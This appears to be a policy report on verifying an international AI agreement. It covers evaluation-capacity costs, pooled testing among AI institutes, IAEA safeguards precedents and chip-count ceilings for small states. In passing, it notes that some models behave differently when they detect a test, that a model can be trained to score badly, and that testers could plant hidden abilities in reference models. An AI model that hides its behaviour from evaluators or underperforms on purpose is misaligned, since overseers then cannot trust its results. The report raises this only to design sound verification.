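Even the cheapest level of evaluation capacity is much better than none. The estimate below gives the cost of three levels in millions of dollars a year, with each level including the ones before it. An office for critical reading studies other people's test results and advises its government on how much to trust them. An office that re-runs tests runs published tests on new models and checks the reported scores. An institute for original testing designs its own dangerous-capability tests and runs them on models without safeguards.

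| | Critical reading | Re-running published tests | Original testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 people: 1.05 | 10 people: 3.5 | 54 people: 18.9 |
| Model use | 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Human comparison groups | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Outside specialists | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Servers and secure facilities | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| **Total at US staff costs** | **1.15** | **4.2** | **26.8** |
| **Total at $100,000 per employee** | **0.4** | **1.7** | **13.3** |

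In the first total, each staff member costs $350,000, a figure from IFP. The office that re-runs tests examines ten models a year on 200 tasks, making five attempts per task at $30 each, and owns two H100 servers that it replaces every three years. The institute for original testing has 12 technical staff for each of four areas (biology and chemistry, cyber security, autonomous behaviour, and safeguards) and six people to run it. It spends $200,000 on using each of ten models, close to the cost of Epoch AI's Erdős runs. For human comparison, it runs one trial with 400 novices, which costs $800,000 in pay and another $800,000 for laboratories and supervision, and it measures how long people take on 50 software tasks. Outside specialists cost 10 percent of the American pay bill, as in IFP's model. The $2 million for facilities is a guess.

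The total for original testing is close to IFP's $26 million for a limited centre, but this is only weak confirmation because both estimates use the same salary. The lower totals suit a country where engineers earn less. The lower figure is believable for critical reading but probably too low for original testing, because people who can design these tests can move to London or San Francisco, and an institute that pays $100,000 including overheads will lose them.

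IFP assumes that a government can build most of its tests at the start, use them for years and then move the engineers to other work, which would make the later years cheaper. The assumption holds for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because those tests change little. It is doubtful for tests of ability, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes the strongest models. This report's estimate therefore includes a permanent design staff.

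### What each level buys

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed every attack on a cyber range. An office for critical reading would ask how many attempts the model had, what the budget was for each, whether the safeguards were on, and whether anyone had looked for a better scaffold. If the model had ten attempts at $20 each with its safeguards on, the result would be almost no evidence of what a criminal could do with it. The office could also recognise estimates presented as measurements, such as a figure for how long a task takes humans when nobody timed them. Three competent people can do this work for many models because others do the testing.

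Re-running a developer's tests helps a state check whether the developer ran and reported them honestly and carefully. The UK institute publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so other governments can start with the same tools. If a developer claims a score of 40 percent on a published test and three governments each get 60, something is wrong with the claim. Published tests become less reliable over time because their questions and answers spread on the internet, and later models may have seen them in training. A model could then score well because it remembers the answers, or badly because its developer trained it to do badly. For this reason, Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret. The most sensitive biology tests are not public, so a state that can only re-run published tests cannot check a developer's results on them.

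New tests are the only way to get early warning of a danger that existing tests do not cover. A team also has to have built such tests to really know how much they can miss.

### Does every member need original tests?

On these assumptions, a hundred members that each ran original tests would together spend between $1.3 billion and $2.7 billion a year and need 4,800 technical specialists. If five institutes ran original tests at American salaries and the other 95 members had offices for critical reading, the annual total would fall to between about $170 million and $245 million. Most of the larger sum would pay for repeating the same tests on the same few models.

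Duplicating this work also creates a security risk. An institute that does original testing in biology holds detailed questions about weapons, a model that answers them, and records of the answers. Each additional institute that holds this material gives thieves another target. Nuclear agreements have the same difficulty, because verification cannot require every member to know how to build a bomb.

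Some arguments for wider testing still hold despite these objections. A safeguard that works in English may fail in other languages, and people who speak Kiswahili are better placed to find out than a team in London. A government that buys an AI system for its hospitals or its tax office will want to test that system in its own conditions, whatever any agreement requires. These are reasons for many states to do some testing, but not for each one to run a laboratory trial on bioweapons.

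The case is different for a state that hosts a frontier developer. It should be able to run original tests, or pay somebody else to run them with full access, because it has legal power over the company, the best chance of getting the model early, and a duty to the other members to find out what the company has made. The United States hosts more frontier developers than any other country, yet its centre has less than half the budget that IFP and the estimate above give for original testing. An entry rule that required this capacity of host states would affect the United States before most poor countries, which host no frontier developer.

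### The IAEA's laboratories

Nuclear safeguards inspectors also need rare expertise. They sample nuclear material and wipe surfaces to pick up dust that might reveal undeclared work. Most countries lack the instruments and skills to measure a few particles of uranium. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyzes the samples along with a network of 26 qualified laboratories in 13 states and the European Commission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). About one state in fifteen hosts a laboratory, and lacking one does not lower a state's standing.

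The list includes the United States, Russia and China, and also Brazil, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The agency regularly has laboratories, including some outside the network, analyse the same material and compares their results, which would expose a careless laboratory. It also sends out samples under codes, so a biased laboratory would have to guess which country it was examining.

An AI agreement could copy much of this. A verification body would keep a small testing staff, qualify perhaps a dozen national institutes and publish how each did in comparison tests, so that no institute would have to take another's competence on trust. Its staff could make the reference material by training models to have a hidden ability that only they knew about, then see which institutes found it.

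Sending samples to several countries is harder with frontier models. An inspector can wipe a surface several times and send the cloths to different countries without harming the owner. A frontier model is one of its developer's most valuable assets, and sending it to five governments would increase the risk of theft. Testers can also often recognise a model from the way it writes, so labelling it with a code would often fail to hide its identity.

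Evaluators can instead bring their tests to the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how to do this with confidential computing, a feature of recent chips. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and they run code that both have read. Each keeps its input private, and both see only the final result. The board warns that this is probably not secure against every state. For the most sensitive cases, it suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Either arrangement would suit tests with a fixed list of questions better than a cyber range, where evaluators need to read everything the model did to understand the score.

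### Joint tests among AI institutes

A looser form of pooling already exists. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. They have tested models together in several exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, led by Singapore and Japan, members tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. In the third, whose results were published in July 2025, members tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on leaks and fraud and the UK leading the work on cyber security.

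The exercises have taught members more about how to test models than about how dangerous the models are. Institutes using the same model and the same questions could get different scores because they set the model up differently, gave it a different number of attempts or used another model to mark the answers. Nuclear laboratories need to compare their results for the same reason. If an agreement ever treats a score as evidence of a violation, two institutes that disagree will need to know whether the model or the method caused the difference. The network is the only body that has practised working this out across many governments.

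Kenya was able to join the testing without its own institute, and the language work needed people who could judge whether an answer in Kiswahili was harmful. Poorer members can bring skills to pooled testing that rich ones would otherwise have to buy.

The network still falls short of the IAEA's. It has worked on models that were already public, participation is voluntary, and no member has to accept the results. China was not a member when the network took its new name, whereas Chinese laboratories analyse samples for the IAEA. Chinese institutions have shown interest in pooling this work. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, written for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in testing and verification than in setting up institutions. They call for coordinated evaluations whose evidence different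 countries can compare and review. Zeng leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. That institute and a Western one could jointly test an open-weight model without a treaty, since both can download it.

### Whether a state can rely on others' tests

The serious objection to pooling is that a state without its own laboratory has to trust the states that have one. If the United States announces that a Chinese model is dangerous, or that an American one is safe, Kenya or Indonesia cannot check the claim. The countries that do the testing also have the most to gain from selling AI or discrediting a rival's models.

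Recent events in the United States give the objection some force. By November 2026 the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, and Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Whoever is right, foreign governments can no longer read the centre's reasoning, so an office set up to read evaluations critically could not assess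 its work.

Testers' independence from AI companies is another concern. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That may be a sensible bargain for a laboratory that uses models as tools, but a testing institute that accepted such credits would depend on the companies it was judging. Institutes have a reason to accept them, because original testing is expensive, partly because developers charge for use of their models. A rule that developers must give qualified testers free use, without choosing the testers, would remove this conflict of interest at little cost to the developers.

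A state gains more from having several testers than from having its own. Suppose each of three institutes has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. In practice the chance is higher, since institutes that share software and published questions will miss some of the same things. Rival institutes help because they build different tests and have reasons to expose each other's mistakes. When American and Chinese institutes agree that a model can carry out an attack, a third country has strong grounds to believe them. Their agreement that a model is safe is less convincing, since both countries want to sell models abroad, so the group of testers should include at least one institute from a country with no frontier developer.

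A state with its own national laboratory would still have to trust the developer to hand over the model that customers use and to say truthfully whether a stronger version exists. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A state that spent $27 million a year on original testing would be more likely to notice these problems, but it would still need inspectors, legal powers or whistleblowers in the country where the developer works, and it would get those through the agreement.

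A state without a laboratory needs to be able to challenge a result. An agreement could give every member the right to see how a test was done, to ask a different qualified institute to repeat it, and to send an observer. These rights cost the member nothing, but using them well requires staff who can read a test report, which costs about $400,000 a year on the lower salary assumption. Four neighbouring countries could share one such office for $100,000 a year each, and training programmes could supply some of its staff. A state with no AI chips should not have to hire these staff before joining, since not having them would harm only that state. A state that hosts a frontier developer should be required to have a law that lets qualified foreign institutes test the developer's models before release. The United States has no such law and relies on companies that agree to take part.

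## Reduced duties for states with few chips

Most of the cost of a chip-counting office is fixed, so for a state with a few dozen chips it is out of proportion to the risk. Nuclear safeguards had the same problem in the early 1970s, when many states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons had hardly any nuclear material to inspect. The IAEA responded with the small quantities protocol (SQP), an addition to a state's safeguards agreement that suspends many duties while the state has little or no nuclear material. About half of the 191 states with safeguards agreements have one.

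According to an IAEA guide for states with small quantities protocols, the aim is to reduce the burden on these states "while retaining the integrity of the safeguards system". The first version of the protocol reduced the burden but weakened the system, and the IAEA has spent two decades replacing it. An AI agreement could borrow from the revised version, but it would have to account for chips that become more capable each year and can reach a buyer within weeks.

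### What the 1974 protocol suspended

A state qualified if its nuclear material stayed under a ceiling and none of it was in a facility such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. The ceiling comes from paragraph 37 of the model safeguards agreement, which lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, issued in 1974, gives the amounts:

- one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium
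- ten metric tons in total of natural uranium and slightly depleted uranium
- twenty metric tons of uranium depleted to 0.5 percent or below
- twenty metric tons of thorium

Enriched uranium counts more towards the one-kilogram limit the closer it is to weapons material. At 20 percent enrichment and above, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so five kilograms of 20 percent uranium reach the limit. Below 20 percent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. For reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, the factor is 5 × 0.04², or 0.008, so a state could hold 125 kilograms. One fuel assembly for a large power reactor contains roughly four times as much. A kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of what the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. A state can therefore hold research samples under the limit, but not enough material for a power reactor or a weapon.

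Part I of a safeguards agreement contains the state's promises, and Part II contains the procedures for checking them. For a state that met both conditions, the 1974 protocol suspended all of Part II except five of its roughly seventy articles. The state still had to report imports and exports of nuclear material, which it could do once a year. It also had to warn the IAEA before it went over the ceiling, or six months before it put nuclear material into a facility. It did not have to send an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA lost the right to conduct any inspections.

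Part I, which stayed in force, obliges every state to maintain a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC), the national counterpart of a compute registry. Even a state with a few grams of uranium was therefore formally required to keep accounts, but the IAEA had no means of checking whether it did.

The bigger flaw was that the protocol suspended the duties that would have shown whether a state qualified for it. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that without an initial report or inspections, the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified. In effect, the agency granted the protocol if it had no information that called the state's eligibility into question.

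### The 2005 revision and its record

In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, concluded that the small quantities protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons treaties, the Board considered two remedies and chose to change the protocol's text. Its decision of 20 September 2005 kept the protocol but made three changes, which the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out. A state now has to send an initial report, the IAEA can inspect, and a state loses access to the protocol once it has an existing or planned facility. Eligibility therefore ends when a state decides to build a facility, rather than when nuclear material arrives.

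The revised text leaves thirty articles of Part II in force instead of five. It restores ad hoc inspections, which check the initial report and any changes since, and special inspections, which the IAEA can request when a state's information is inadequate. Routine inspections and regular accounting reports stay suspended. A state with little material still has much less to do than one with reactors, but the IAEA can check its claim to have little.

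The Board could change the standard text but not the protocols that states had already signed. Each of those states had to agree to the new text in an exchange of letters. According to the IAEA, on 30 June 2025 the revised text was in force for 86 states and the original was still in force for 13, compared with 81 and 18 a year earlier.

Each year the IAEA states whether a country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use, but it eventually stopped drawing this conclusion for states that kept the original protocol. For 2024 it drew a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. For 2025 it drew a conclusion for 179 states, leaving 11 without one, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the agency's annual report. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia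 had switched from the original protocol during the year.

This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier for AI members with poor records, who would join but not receive a clean report. The nuclear record gives it modest support. The number of states with the original text fell from 18 to 11 in the eighteen months after the agency announced in mid-2024 that it could no longer draw conclusions about them. But a missing conclusion does little harm to a state with no nuclear trade to protect. The EU was still urging the remaining states to act more than twenty years after the decision, in a statement to the Board published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

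An AI agreement should allow the terms of any exemption to be changed for all members at once. The MIRI draft would allow this because its Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus. Members without a seat on the Council would then have no vote on their own duties, so they would have reason to insist that the treaty limit what the Council can change.

### Saudi Arabia's nineteen years under the old text

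Most states with the original protocol were of little interest to inspectors, but Saudi Arabia was the exception. It concluded its protocol in 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* (2020), shortly before the Board stopped approving the old text. It later began building a small research reactor in Riyadh and planning a nuclear power plant, and it wanted to enrich uranium eventually.

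None of these plans ended the exemption. The test in the original text was whether a facility contained nuclear material, and an unfuelled reactor contains none. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* explains that the suspended procedures included those the IAEA uses to check that a facility matches its declared design. The agency therefore had no automatic right to check a reactor during construction. Under the 2005 criteria, the decision to build would alone have restored the full duties.

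Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) reported that Saudi Arabia announced in September 2023 that it would give up the protocol, but the country gave no date. A year later, VOA noted no immediate signs that it had followed through. The government had already filed its request in July 2024 and was finishing the detailed arrangements with the agency so that the change could take effect by the end of December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Switch from SQP to Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement with IAEA*. The IAEA lists the rescission among its changes for 2024.

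Ordinary safeguards may not be enough for the uranium enrichment Saudi Arabia plans. In July 2026 it reached a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that would allow enrichment, according to Murphy (2026), *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*. The deal does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said a separate agreement would give the agency "very, very similar" powers over enrichment and other sensitive activities. The details had not been settled in September.

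Saudi Arabia did not break the rules of its protocol, and nothing in these reports suggests that it hid material. But for nineteen years it chose when to accept closer checks, and it accepted them when it wanted foreign reactors. The reactor supplier's bargaining power probably mattered more than the Board's disapproval. Chip exporters would have the same kind of influence over a state that wanted more chips than an AI exemption allowed.

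### An AI counterpart, clause by clause

None of the proposals described so far exempts small states. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, but a state with one cluster of 17 has the same reporting duties as a state with a million chips. An AI version of the protocol could have five clauses.

| Clause | Nuclear protocol, 1974 | Nuclear protocol, 2005 | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
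| Ceiling | 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent; no material in a facility | Same amounts; no facility, existing or planned | 100 H100-equivalents in the country; no covered cluster |
| Initial declaration | Suspended | Required | Required, with a list of the records searched |
| Inspection | Suspended | Ad hoc and special inspections only | Visits within 24 hours; no permanent presence |
| Notice | Six months before material enters a facility | As soon as the state decides to build | When the buyer places a large order |
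| Loss of the exemption | When a condition fails | When a condition fails | When a condition fails; new chips wait until full duties apply |

The figure of 100 follows from the same arithmetic as for missing chips. A prohibited run under the MIRI draft takes about 11,700 chip-days, so the number of chips multiplied by the days between checks has to stay below that figure. A higher training limit raises the safe ceiling in proportion:

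| Training limit | One check a year | A check every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 32 chips | 130 chips |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 chips | 13,000 chips |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | 32,000 chips | 130,000 chips |

A ceiling of 100 under the MIRI limit leaves some margin if checks come every 90 days, the same interval at which the draft already requires members to update their registers. The verification body could do some checks by video, picking a few serial numbers and asking the owners to show those chips that day, and also send inspectors at random times. Video is weaker evidence than a visit, so it would suit only groups of chips that are each too small to matter.

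The second condition, that no covered cluster exists, corresponds to the nuclear rule on facilities. Without it, an exempt state could legally have 100 chips in one network, and that network could complete the run in 117 days. A chip count would not detect the run, because no chip would have moved.

The 1974 protocol left out the initial declaration, which needs the most care when a state has few or no chips to declare. A government that reports no AI chips should name the customs records, distributors, universities and government bodies it consulted, so that the verification body can tell whether the report is based on a search or a guess.

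Inspectors need a standing right to visit the listed places and, if sales records or a tip point elsewhere, other places too. These visits take little staff time. If two inspectors spent three days a year in each of 100 states with the exemption, that would take 600 days of work, or three full-time inspectors at 200 days each. The main burden on the host state is passing the law that lets inspectors in.

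The buyer and the seller should both give notice when the buyer places an order that would take the country above 50 chips, half the ceiling, or create a covered cluster. Under the MIRI draft, the verification body would learn of every lawful transfer anyway, but requiring notice from the buyer as well would help catch purchases that the seller conceals.

A state should lose the exemption without a vote. UNIDIR notes that the nuclear protocol stops operating as soon as a state fails either condition, but under the original text, often only the state itself could notice. With chips, the verification body would know from its own approvals when a shipment would break the ceiling. It could hold that shipment until the state has its full registry and staff, and the buyers would then press their government to build its national authority quickly. The MIRI draft allows new members 120 days to submit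 a register. A grace period of that length after delivery would be too long, since 101 networked chips could complete a prohibited run in 116 days.

With these clauses, a small state would need far fewer staff than the office of seven to ten people estimated earlier. Four register updates at two days each, one three-day inspection visit with two officials, and ten transfer reports at half a day each would take 19 staff days a year. If searching customs and distributors' records took another 40 days, and legal work and correspondence 40 more, the total would be about 100 days, or half a post. An existing telecoms regulator or customs service could take on that work. The 40 days for searching are a guess, and a state with an active smuggling trade would need many more.

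A ceiling for each state also creates a loophole. A hundred exempt states with 100 chips each would have 10,000 in total, and one company could own them all through local subsidiaries. The nuclear ceiling has the same gap in theory, since a kilogram of plutonium in each of 99 states would be enough for about twelve bombs, but nobody could easily collect it because it would have to be physically moved across borders. Chips in different countries can work together over the internet, though slowly for now. The verification body should therefore also count chips by owner, and a company above the ceiling should have to register all its chips wherever they are.

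### Three states under the protocol

Suppose a state has 40 H100-equivalents, with 16 at each of two universities and 8 at the weather service. It is under the ceiling and has no covered cluster, so it qualifies for reduced duties. If the universities and the weather service pooled their chips in one network, the cluster could complete a prohibited run in about 293 days. One inspection on a random day of the year would have an 80 percent chance of falling during the run, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

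Under the nuclear rule the whole state would lose its exemption, a severe response to three public bodies sharing their computers. It would make more sense to apply the full duties to the pooled site and leave the rest of the country exempt. The site would have to report its training runs and accept monitoring, and the state would need more staff time but not a new agency. The universities could also avoid the problem by keeping the servers on slow connections, though this would hinder their research somewhat.

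Under the MIRI draft, a state with 4,000 chips needs the full registry, because those chips in one network could complete a prohibited run in about three days, too quickly for any practical schedule of visits to catch. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need 293 days, as 40 chips do under the draft's lower limit, and the state would be well below the ceiling of 13,000 chips that goes with checks every 90 days. A government that wants to know whether it could join an AI agreement without building an agency should therefore look first at the training limit, which affects the answer more than the wording of any exemption.

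The third state has no chips, but its companies rent them abroad, which its declaration of zero would not show. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 11,700 chip-days of a prohibited run would cost about $560,000, which a medium-sized company could afford. The nuclear protocol counts material that a state has "under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". An AI version that copied the phrase would invite a dispute over who controls rented chips, because the tenant decides what they compute but the cloud provider can switch them off.

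When a company rents chips abroad, the host country should list them, since its provider already has the customer's details. The company's home state may be exempt from duties about chips, but it should still forbid its companies to carry out prohibited training anywhere, keep records that show who owns them, and answer when a host asks about a customer. A state that owns no servers could still fail at these duties, particularly if it earns money by registering foreign companies and asking few questions.

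### How a fixed ceiling erodes

The nuclear ceilings have stayed the same for half a century, but a ceiling on chips would become outdated sooner. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years N chips can do what N × gᵗ chips could do at the start. The table uses g = 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and a faster rate of g = 6.

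| Years after the agreement starts | 100 chips do the work of (3 times a year) | 100 chips do the work of (6 times a year) | Ceiling with constant risk (3 times) | Ceiling with constant risk (6 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 33 | 17 |
| 2 | 900 | 3,600 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 21,600 | 4 | less than 1 |

After two years, a state at the ceiling could do what took 900 chips at the start, or 3,600 at the faster rate, without buying more chips or breaking any rule. To keep the risk constant, the ceiling would have to fall within three years to four chips, half of a standard server, or to zero at the faster rate.

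Despite this erosion, the ceiling will still keep an exempt state from secretly exceeding the training limit, because a hundred H100s will still need 117 days for 10²⁴ operations in 2029. But those operations will produce a more capable model, so the training limit will go out of date, and the exemption with it. If the Council lowered the limit ninefold after two years to compensate, the ceiling for a check every 90 days would have to fall from 130 chips to 14. The limit and the ceiling belong in the same clause, so that nobody can change one and forget the other.

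The table may overstate the problem. The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient algorithms, and if the ban worked, g would be much closer to 1. Published gains also come from developers with skilled staff, and a university with 40 old chips may not achieve them for years. Finally, a model that would have been a serious hacking threat in 2026 may be less of one when defenders have much stronger models, although some other outputs, such as instructions for making a pathogen, are no less harmful because a better model exists elsewhere.

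Even at half the assumed pace, a ceiling would need revision every few years. The nuclear text would make that difficult because it lets the Board replace the amounts in paragraph 37 only with "greater amounts", while an AI agreement needs the power to lower the ceiling. A ceiling set as a share of the world's chips would be worse than a fixed one, because it would rise as the world's stock grew.

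The treaty could lower the ceiling automatically each year, which would be predictable but crude. If the ceiling fell threefold each year, the state with 40 chips would lose its exemption after about ten months without having done anything, and it might reasonably consider that unfair. Governments could instead let every exemption expire after two years and renew it under whatever ceiling then applied. That would give small states time to prepare and avoid the problem in nuclear agreements, where old texts stay in force because nobody has to revisit them. The risk would still grow ninefold over those two years at the lower rate, so the first ceiling should be lower than the verification body thinks it could tolerate at the start.

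If efficiency keeps improving at near the estimated rate, an exemption based on the number of chips will be temporary under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. Small states would do better to negotiate for duties that grow with the number of chips. Counting 40 chips takes a day, but a small state cannot easily afford the fixed staff. It could ask to be excused from employing its own investigators and director for as long as its total stays small, even after the ceiling has fallen below that total.

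### How fast a state can outgrow the exemption

In its planning guidance, the IAEA expects a country new to nuclear power to take 10 to 15 years from first seriously considering a plant to opening it. The government has to choose a site, train a regulator, sign contracts and build the plant, and satellites can see the construction. A state that loses the nuclear exemption when it decides to build therefore has years to hire accountants and inspectors before the first fuel arrives.

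A hundred H100s cost about $3.1 million and fit in thirteen servers, which together weigh less than two tonnes. With cooling, they draw about 140 kilowatts, which many existing server rooms could supply. A bank or a ministry could have them running within weeks of ordering, if the supplier had stock. Larger projects take months. In 2024 the American company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, less than the six months' warning that the 1974 protocol required. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol about fifteen months after announcing that it would. In that time, 26 networked H100s could have completed a run that the MIRI draft prohibits.

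When the IAEA plans inspections, it now estimates for many states how long each possible route to a weapon would take. It treats any route of two years or less as near-term and checks it more often. The number of chips a state owns is a poor guide to how many it could have within a year. By the IAEA's standard, any state with a few million dollars and a willing seller is close to exceeding an AI ceiling of 100 chips, even if it owns none today.

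Chip sales are the only part of this process slow enough to control. If every lawful shipment needs the verification body's approval, an exempt state can grow its chip stock only as fast as the body allows, and its light duties are safe for roughly as long as exporters enforce the rules. Where smuggling is common, the exemption would be reckless, because a state could exceed its chip ceiling without any order on record. The verification body could therefore set a lower ceiling for states on known smuggling routes, or visit them more often. Malaysia and its neighbours would call that discrimination, so the body would need to publish its criteria, such as unexplained gaps between exporters' and importers' records, to show that it was treating states fairly.

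## What aid can build, judged by IAEA experience

Under a low training limit, a poor country that hosts a few thousand AI chips would be far above the ceiling for reduced duties, so it would have to carry out the full ones. Other members could help by providing capacity-building aid for compliance, which is money, staff, training or equipment that enables a state to carry out its duties. This aid should produce something that other members can check, such as a law in force or a register that matches the chips on site. Aid for using AI pays for things like computing time for universities or software for clinics and farms. An engineer who learned to run a cluster through such aid might later inspect one, but a country could receive it for years and still have no list of its chips.

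The IAEA has trained states in safeguards for more than forty years, and its record is the best available guide to what compliance aid can do. In its report on safeguards in 2019, the IAEA found that some states still had no national accounting system, almost fifty years after the NPT came into force. Some national authorities lacked the legal powers, money or technical skills they needed, or were not independent of the operators they supervised. Nineteen states had not yet sent their first inventory of nuclear material or their first declarations under the Additional Protocol. Training had not been enough for these states, and the agency began to design more intensive help.

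### How the IAEA helps states

The IAEA's lawyers help governments draft nuclear laws. They compare a draft with the state's obligations, go through the gaps with the ministry's lawyers and suggest wording. In 2024 they held a briefing for a joint review of Ghana's nuclear law and safeguards regulations. Outsiders can do much of the drafting, but the legislature still has to find time to pass the law.

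Training reaches far more states. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA ran more than 20 training events for people who work in national accounting systems, and trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, an average of two or three per state. If an authority has eight staff and one in five leaves each year, it needs one or two newly trained people a year just to replace them. Courses on this scale could maintain a small authority but would take many years to build one. A few young professionals get much more training through a nine-month traineeship. It had eight participants in 2024 and has trained 191 people from 75 states since 1983, fewer than five a year.

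A state can also ask the IAEA to review its accounting system. The IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) sends a team that reviews six areas with the state's officials: laws and regulations, accounting and reporting, export and import controls, the information system, inspections, and staffing. The team then recommends improvements. An AI agreement could use this list almost unchanged, with chips in place of nuclear material. It would have to add cloud providers' checks on their customers, because people can use chips in another country over the internet.

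Such a review does not need many people. A similar IAEA mission, on the physical security of nuclear material in Zimbabwe, had seven members, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only one worked for the IAEA, while the leader came from Côte d'Ivoire and the experts from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States and Zambia.

Since 2020 the IAEA has combined these kinds of help for selected states in a programme called COMPASS, the Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative. It is open to any state with a safeguards agreement. An ISSAS mission identifies what a state needs. The state and the IAEA then agree on a work plan with a timeline and performance indicators. The agency looks for up to three partner states with suitable experience to supply experts or training. Staff check progress against the plan every three months.

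Preparation is slow. The second group of states, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, joined in January 2024 for a cycle that runs to 2026. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, the assessments took until July and the work plans until August. Bolivia's mission did not finish until March 2025. The brief counts 16 activities in 2024, but eight were launch events and bilateral meetings. Of the other eight, five were for Bangladesh, including a practice inspection at its new nuclear power plant, and three were for Ghana. Bolivia and Cameroon spent most of the first year of a three-year programme preparing for it. The IAEA counted 20 activities across the four countries between July 2024 and June 2025, a period that overlaps with the brief's.

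Richer members supply much of the money and many of the people through member-state support programmes. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 23 states and the European Commission as having one. Besides giving money, these members donate equipment, do research, open their nuclear plants for training, and lend experts whose salaries they continue to pay. UKNNL's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* describes Britain's programme, which the energy ministry funds and the national nuclear laboratory manages. Most of this support strengthens the agency's own inspectors and instruments, but some reaches poorer states through COMPASS, which had 18 partners by June 2025.

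The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, which all members must fund, while COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions. In 2019 the agency spent €142.9 million on safeguards from the regular budget and €20.2 million from voluntary contributions. Inspections therefore have more secure funding than the aid that helps states prepare for them. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement could end up with inspectors but few national registers for them to inspect.

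### What the COMPASS pilot achieved

The pilot ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The agency planned for it to take two years, but it took two and a half. According to the IAEA's *COMPASS*, the agency carried out 96 activities, or about 14 per state, including legal advice, training, and the provision of computer systems and equipment.

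The IAEA credits the pilot with better technical capabilities and with new laws, regulations "and/or" procedures across the seven states. That wording does not distinguish a state that passed a law from one that wrote an office manual. A Malaysian nuclear official called the programme "a game changer" and said it had helped her department review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve its training. Such changes matter because a licence condition, for example, can oblige a hospital or factory to keep records that nobody kept before. But better rules and training do not show that the accounts became more accurate.

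Better accounting would show up in how many days late a state's reports arrived, how often it had to correct them, and how often inspectors found something that the books did not list. The IAEA already receives the reports and makes the inspections, so it could calculate these figures for each state before and after the pilot. Its published accounts of the pilot give none of them. These accounts come from the agency itself, and *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2022) was also written entirely by IAEA staff. The published evidence shows that the programme delivered activities and that the recipients adopted documents, but not that their accounting improved.

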